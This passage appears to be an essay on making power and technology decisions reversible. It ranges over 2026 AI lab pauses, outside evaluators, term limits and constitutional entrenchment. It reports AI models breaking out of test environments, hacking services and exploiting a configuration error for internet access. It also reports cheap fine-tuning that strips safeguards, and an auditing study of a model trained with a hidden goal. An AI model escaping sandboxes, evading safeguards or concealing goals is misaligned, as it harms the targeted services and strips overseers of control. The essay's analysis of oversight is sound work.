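Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training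 run stayed on hold while it tested its safeguards. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses were expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new security work, and estimated that monitoring its models required about 20% extra computing power, so a rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20% more work on the same machines. But both companies paused after an accident, as von Neumann would have predicted, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document, so it could change the standard outsiders might use to judge it.

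OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved this work into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. It resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If a rival can't tell whether a pause has ended, it has little reason to pause as well.

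In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked companies to coordinate on a slower pace, and governments to cooperate eventually. He also wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this access without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. This commitment did not oblige either company to slow down.

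Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that it had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those redactions.

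This makes outsiders more likely to notice a broken promise, but does little to punish one. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Unlike a Parliament, METR can't remove Anthropic's managers or cut off the company's money. But Anthropic's customers, employees and regulators would notice if it threw METR out, so the threat of embarrassment is at least a weak penalty.

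OpenAI has moved more slowly. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

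The broadest promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord is not legally binding, imposes no penalties and puts no government agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), described the approach as "self-policing". Jonas had used the same word to mean that people should restrain their power, but none of these four measures requires a company to build less.

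The accord has since become a little more specific. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to tell when a company has broken its word. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force, which would add a penalty. The agreement would still not apply to Chinese developers, none of whom signed it.

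### When have limits held?

The table leaves out Japan, because the shoguns mostly limited other people.

| Promise | Value of what the holder gave up | Could outsiders check? | Had rivals accepted the same limit? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Partly | Not at first | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | High, in its leaders' view | Hardly at all | Yes | No |
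| South Africa, nuclear weapons | Low by 1990 | Yes, after the fact | It had no nuclear-armed neighbour | Yes |
| Anthropic, pledge to pause | High and rising | Partly | No | Less than three years |

The promises that lasted required their holders to give up little military strength. Inspectors could count the uranium in South Africa, which seems to have helped, and the lack of inspections helped the Soviet Union cheat. Binding rivals to the same limits was not enough by itself, since the Soviet Union broke its promise even though its main rival had already disarmed. Binding rivals may matter more for AI, because a company that stops training gives its competitors an advantage.

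A holder that gives up a technology also has to believe what others promise in return. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so they might not have protected it, but other governments may still conclude that disarming is dangerous.

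Three promises about weapons are too few to establish a rule. Even if only 30% of such promises lasted, at least two out of three would last about 22% of the time by chance. The sample is also biased, because we know about the Soviet breach only through an accident, defectors and a change of government. Other governments may have cheated without anyone finding out.

If any one holder of a technology could use it to end humanity, safety would depend on every holder keeping their promises. This is one reason some people favour a monopoly.

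A monopolist could also limit himself at less risk than anyone else, since he would have no rival to lose to. But nobody could punish him for changing his mind. The rules he imposed on others, like the shoguns' rules for gunsmiths or the inspections the United States wanted before it would give up the bomb under the Baruch Plan, would not limit him. To make his own promise believable, he would have to give somebody else the power to catch him breaking it and make him stop, and he would then no longer have a monopoly on control.

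## How can control be arranged so that mistakes can be undone?

A monopolist who gave somebody else the power to stop him might pick the wrong person. Political philosophers from Plato to Marx tried to avoid such mistakes by asking who should rule. Karl Popper thought no answer could be safe, because even a free vote may put a tyrant in power. In *From the archives*, Popper (1988) instead asked the more practical question of how people can set up a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

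Popper claimed only that majorities can undo a bad choice at the next election, not that they are usually right. The Athenians similarly used ostracism, a vote to exile a politician they feared. The vote required no proof of wrongdoing, but the exiled politician kept his property and could return after ten years, so a mistaken vote did limited harm.

In *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987), Popper said it doesn't matter who rules if people can remove the government peacefully. He argued that a government that knows it can be removed has a strong incentive to keep people content. But American voters can dismiss a president only every four years, and a president could start a nuclear war in minutes. Popper's test guards against rulers who can't be removed, but it doesn't address the irreversible effects of what a ruler does before being removed.

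Popper also thought voters need to know whom to blame. He opposed proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions, whose members can each blame the others. Much of Europe has used it for decades and still changes governments peacefully, so he probably exaggerated. But his worry applies to any shared control of a technology. If a committee votes in secret and makes a serious mistake, nobody outside knows which members to replace.

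### Changing a technology before people depend on it

A technology may be hard to change by the time people want to change it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people could easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

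*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Everyone now knows about the pollution, but change is hard because whole cities depend on cars.

Sometimes the harms are easier to foresee. Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. Within two years, several workers who made the additive had died, and doctors had warned that exhaust fumes might poison the public. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead, worked for the company that sold the additive, and regulators relied on a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Collingridge thought it was dangerous to let a few experts dominate any field.

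Collingridge thought early predictions were hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. He defined these as decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage quickly and cheaply. In practice this means keeping alternatives available and preferring many small units to a few large ones. His warning signs included long construction times, heavy investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found such features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

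Flexibility costs money, though, and Marvin Croy objects that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without making the predictions Collingridge had given up on. Suppose a country can build one large plant for $1,000 million or ten small ones that together do the same work for $130 million each. If it builds a single small plant first and the design has a fatal flaw, it loses $130 million instead of $1,000 million. If the design is sound, building all ten plants costs $300 million extra. Starting small is cheaper on average only if the chance of a flaw is above about 26%.

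Croy's objection is weaker when a mistake could be catastrophic. If the flaw would also cause $20 billion of damage in the large plant, and a tenth as much in a small one, starting small is cheaper whenever the chance of a flaw is above about 1.6%. People would still need to estimate the danger, but only very roughly. Croy himself recommends making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct.

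Collingridge thought that learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. But Genus and Stirling point out that he didn't explain how to decide which people a technology affects, or how those people could influence decisions when others are much more powerful.

### The value of waiting

If a decision will be hard to correct, it may be better to wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year showed that waiting can be worth giving up some benefits now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a landowner could clear for farming. The value of the crops is fairly certain, but the forest might contain very valuable genetic information. If the landowner keeps the forest for now, he can still clear it later, but he can't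 undo the clearing.

Suppose an irreversible choice is equally likely to be worth +100 or −60. Making it now has an expected value of 20 (half of 100 minus half of 60). Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect, but would reduce the gain from 100 to 90. Anyone who waits will go ahead only if the news is good, so waiting offers an even chance of 90 or nothing, for an expected value of 45.

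Waiting helps only if people learn enough from it. If a year of study gave the right answer 60% of the time, waiting would be worth 15, which is less than going ahead. The study would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for waiting to be the better choice. Waiting is also unnecessary if mistakes can be corrected with little loss. If people could go ahead at once and undo a bad result for a total loss of less than 10, going ahead would be worth more than 45.

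Economists have debated how far the argument extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, say it applies widely and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Even where the argument applies, its effect can be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting favoured more conservation, but mattered considerably less than factors such as how much the forests were worth to people in other countries.

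Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that waiting for better climate science might avoid spending on unnecessary controls, but the planet would keep warming in the meantime. Amodei (2026) faced a similar problem with AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In January he recommended limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones, because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. But he also thought extremely powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and governments can easily take that long to pass a law. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

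Rivals can also make waiting a bad choice. If somebody else will take the opportunity first with probability *q*, leaving nothing for the person who waited, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 45, which is less than 20 when *q* is above about 56%. In a model of competing investors, Grenadier (2002) similarly found that competition "drastically erodes the value of the option to wait".

The pressure to act is greater if a rival's mistake would hurt everyone. Anyone who waited would then have an even chance of losing 60 whenever a rival acted first, so waiting would be worth 45 − 75*q*. In the table, acting at once is always worth 20.

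| Chance that a rival acts first | Value of waiting if a rival's mistake hurts only the rival | Value of waiting if it hurts everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 45 |
| 20% | 36 | 30 |
| 33% | 30 | 20 |
| 56% | 20 | 3 |
| 80% | 9 | −15 |

If each rival independently has a 20% chance of acting during the year, acting at once becomes the better choice with four rivals in the middle column, but with only two in the last. So selfish rivals have the least reason to wait in the case where a mistake would hurt everyone most. If they could all rely on one another to wait, they would have the full 45 to share.

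### Making rulers leave on time

A term limit removes a leader without anyone having to show that he is bad. It also stops voters from keeping a leader they like, which is why Ginsburg and colleagues describe it as a commitment that a society makes in advance. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied how presidents have tried to get round such limits since 2000, covering 234 incumbents in 106 countries, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term seriously tried to stay, and two-thirds of those succeeded, according to Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*. This means that about 22% of the presidents who reached the end of their term overstayed.

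None of these presidents ignored the constitution outright. Some amended it, and others replaced it and claimed that their term count had restarted. Some delayed elections or installed a successor they expected to control. Others went to court. Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua argued that term limits violated his human rights, and the judges agreed, according to a Defense One article (2020) by members of the research team. Colombia's Constitutional Court was an important exception. It blocked Álvaro Uribe's attempt to run for a third term, and he left office in 2010.

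About a third of the attempts to overstay failed, the great majority because of widespread popular resistance, not a court ruling. A term limit may therefore work mainly by making it obvious when a president has gone too far. Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, also think that term limits are easier to enforce because they are clear. They found that leaders in established democracies nearly always obey term limits, although these countries need them least.

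*Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) suggests barring presidents from consecutive terms instead of barring them from ever being re-elected. A president who can hope to return has less reason to fight the limit, and his opponents can grow stronger while he is out of office. This didn't work in Russia. Vladimir Putin obeyed a ban on third consecutive terms in 2008 by becoming prime minister under a loyal president, and he returned to the presidency four years later. But successors do not always stay loyal. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa's chosen successor held a referendum in 2018 that restored term limits and stopped Correa from coming back.

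Laws can also have expiry dates, so that a power ends unless somebody renews it and its opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it. The East India Company, for example, had to ask Parliament to renew its powers every twenty years. But people who have gained enough power can renew it themselves. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire in 1937. By then only Nazis and their guests sat in the Reichstag, which renewed the act twice, and in 1943 Hitler extended it by decree.

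Expiry dates work better when outsiders know how the government has used its power. In 2001 Congress set an expiry date for 16 new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government had used one of the remaining two to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Without the leak, most members of Congress would probably have had no reason to object.

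### Courts, divided powers and spare operators

Courts can protect people from a ruler only if he can't choose the judges. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's allies in Venezuela's legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with his supporters, so they didn't need to abolish the court or dismiss anyone.

Separated powers are meant to give different people reasons to resist one another. Ball says that America's founders borrowed the idea from Newton's physics, and hoped to balance ambitious people against one another much as gravity keeps planets in orbit. This balance is less reliable than gravity, because if the president, most legislators and most judges belong to the same party, they may have little reason to restrain one another.

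A government that relies on a technology also needs more than one organisation able to operate it, or it can't dismiss the operator without losing the service. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would not depend on one company. Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first flight with a crew, in 2024, and returned without its crew. When Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, quarrelled with President Trump in June 2025, he threatened to withdraw his company's capsule from service. He changed his mind within hours, but the only other spacecraft carrying people to the station at the time was Russian.

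NASA's experience suggests that a spare operator is useful only if it already works. With a dangerous technology, each spare operator could also cause a disaster. A government could reduce this danger by training several organisations to run a system but requiring others' approval before any of them used it.

### Can people protect the power to change things?

Popper's criterion doesn't cover the case where voters replace democrats with people who intend to abolish elections, as Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* points out. Popper's own answer was that no majority, however large, should have the right to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government. The paradox is that people who can change every rule can also give up their power to change rules, so to keep that power they need at least one rule they can't change.

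Most constitutions protect themselves less strictly, by requiring a large majority for amendments. Popper noticed that this still allows people to vote democracy away. The Enabling Act passed with more than the required two-thirds majority, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies. A large majority in parliament may not represent a large majority of voters. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won 53% of the vote in Hungary but more than two-thirds of the seats, and within a year it had passed a new constitution without the support of any other party.

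Another protection is to make people decide twice. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment two times, with an election in between. Suppose there were a 5% chance each decade that a majority would vote to end free elections. The chance of this happening within a century would be about 40%. If the proposal also had to pass a second vote after an election, and had a 30% chance of doing so, the chance over a century would fall to about 14%. The delay also gives opponents time to organise, provided the government doesn't arrest them.

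Two-thirds of both houses can amend most of Germany's 1949 constitution, but Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into states. Article 79 isn't on its own list of protected provisions, so in theory a government might repeal it first and then abolish democracy. Most German lawyers think it is implicitly protected, but nobody has tried to repeal it. Judges also have to decide what the protected principles mean. In 1970 the Constitutional Court upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the security services tap people's phones without telling them or letting them challenge it in court.

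Honduras had an even stricter rule, and it failed. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term, forbade anyone to amend that limit, and stripped any official who proposed doing so of his post. In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he pushed for a vote on rewriting the constitution, which his opponents took as an attempt to stay in power, though he denied it. In 2015 the Supreme Court set the limit aside, and two years later President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term. Because the limit could not be legally amended, people who wanted to change it had to find another way around it, while those who feared a change turned to the army.

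A permanent rule can also protect something terrible. In March 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that it hoped would prevent a civil war. It would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and a different amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

These cases suggest making permanent only what people need to correct other mistakes, such as elections, a free press and protection for the opposition. A tax rate or an economic system should stay open to change, however confident its supporters are. The distinction isn't sharp, because anyone who wants to protect a favourite policy can claim that democracy depends on it. A free press needs money, for example, and some people would say that it also needs private property. Voting rules should also stay open to improvement, since few people would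 want to keep those of 1861.

Permanently protecting people's ability to change their minds is a mild form of lock-in, but it seems the least dangerous kind because it leaves most other questions open. The protection will last only as long as enough people are willing to defend it.

### Safeguards against seizing power with AI

A ruler with enough AI systems might not need soldiers or officials who could refuse him. One response is to train the systems themselves to refuse. Anthropic says in guidelines published in January 2026 that its Claude models should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks them to. 80,000 Hours also suggests training AI to follow the law, and testing companies' rules for their models to check that the rules would not allow a model to help seize power.

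The law may be an unreliable guide to when a system should refuse. A system that served the Nicaraguan government and followed the law would have had no reason to refuse to help Ortega stay in office, because the court had ruled in his favour. A system that used its own judgement might have refused, but it might also refuse to help an elected government put down a coup. One compromise is to let a system decline to take part but never resist being switched off or retrained. It could then refuse but not start anything itself. However, someone who controlled its training could train it not to refuse.

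An AI model's safeguards can be easy to remove. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to change this way, but their owners have far more access than Qi's team had. Outsiders can often get past a model's refusals without retraining it. By the end of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this was taking longer with some newer models.

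Auditors might be able to find out whom a system really serves. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. This is encouraging for auditors with full access, though auditors who can only converse with a model may miss a hidden goal. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody had designed the goal to defeat the best available audit. An engineer who secretly made a system loyal to himself would try much harder to hide that loyalty.

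Ball wants an AI system's actions to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation when they affect bystanders' safety or property. He also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. Both may be possible if tracing applies only to a few dangerous uses, but somebody would have to decide which uses those are.

When the most capable systems are too dangerous to release widely, 80,000 Hours suggests giving several trusted bodies access to them, including Congress and independent auditors. A legislature could then use AI as good as the government's to check the government's actions. Courts might need the same access, since a judge can't review a decision that nobody in the courtroom understands. But overseers are vulnerable if they depend on the people they oversee. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly searched computers that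 the agency had supplied to Senate staff investigating its treatment of prisoners. A legislature would face the same problem if it used a company's own model to investigate that company.

Outsiders can also learn of a plot from an insider. The best evidence on whistleblowers comes from ordinary fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found in 2010 that employees had exposed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light. The share was 41% in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries, so rewards seem to help. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reportedly lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

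Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks mainly by the number of casualties and the cost of the damage, so it may not cover an employee who reports that a system secretly serves the chief executive. No such law would help much if the officials who received the report were part of the plot. A company where AI systems did nearly all the work might also have few employees left to notice anything.

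None of these safeguards has faced a serious attempt to seize power with AI, so the evidence for them comes from laboratory tests and other kinds of wrongdoing. 80,000 Hours says nobody knows yet what works, because so few people have tried anything, and that powerful people might remove safeguards they find inconvenient. It also warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. Spreading the safeguards among several bodies would help with both problems, since a plotter would have to disable all of them without anyone raising the alarm.

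### Good commitments that are too easy to undo

Arrangements that make mistakes easy to undo do the same for good decisions. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, after giving the required six months' notice. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Expiry dates have the same drawback. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it.

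The five countries would say they corrected a mistake, or at least adapted to new circumstances, while supporters of the ban would say the countries gave up a good rule when it was most needed. Making treaties impossible to leave isn't an obvious solution, because governments would sign fewer of them.

A better approach is to consider which decisions people could still correct if they turned out to be wrong. If a government wrongly bans an experiment with a dangerous virus, people lose the benefits until the ban is lifted, but if it wrongly allows the experiment and the virus escapes, a later ban won't undo the escape. So a ban like this should be easy to impose and hard to lift. Suppose that each four-year parliament has a 20% chance of containing a simple majority for lifting the ban, but only a 5% chance of containing a two-thirds majority. The ban would last about 20 years on average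 if a simple majority could lift it, and about 80 years if it took two-thirds.

A mistaken ban would also last longer, which could be disastrous if people needed the research to stop a pandemic. Parliament could allow for this by making it easier to approve a single supervised experiment than to lift the whole ban.

For AI, the same reasoning suggests letting any one of several bodies stop a dangerous training run, and requiring more of them to agree before it restarts. Publishing a dangerous model's weights should need the widest agreement, because nobody can recall them. Keeping the weights secret leaves the developer free to publish them later, but that choice can't be undone either if the developer uses the model to become so powerful that nobody else can make it share control.
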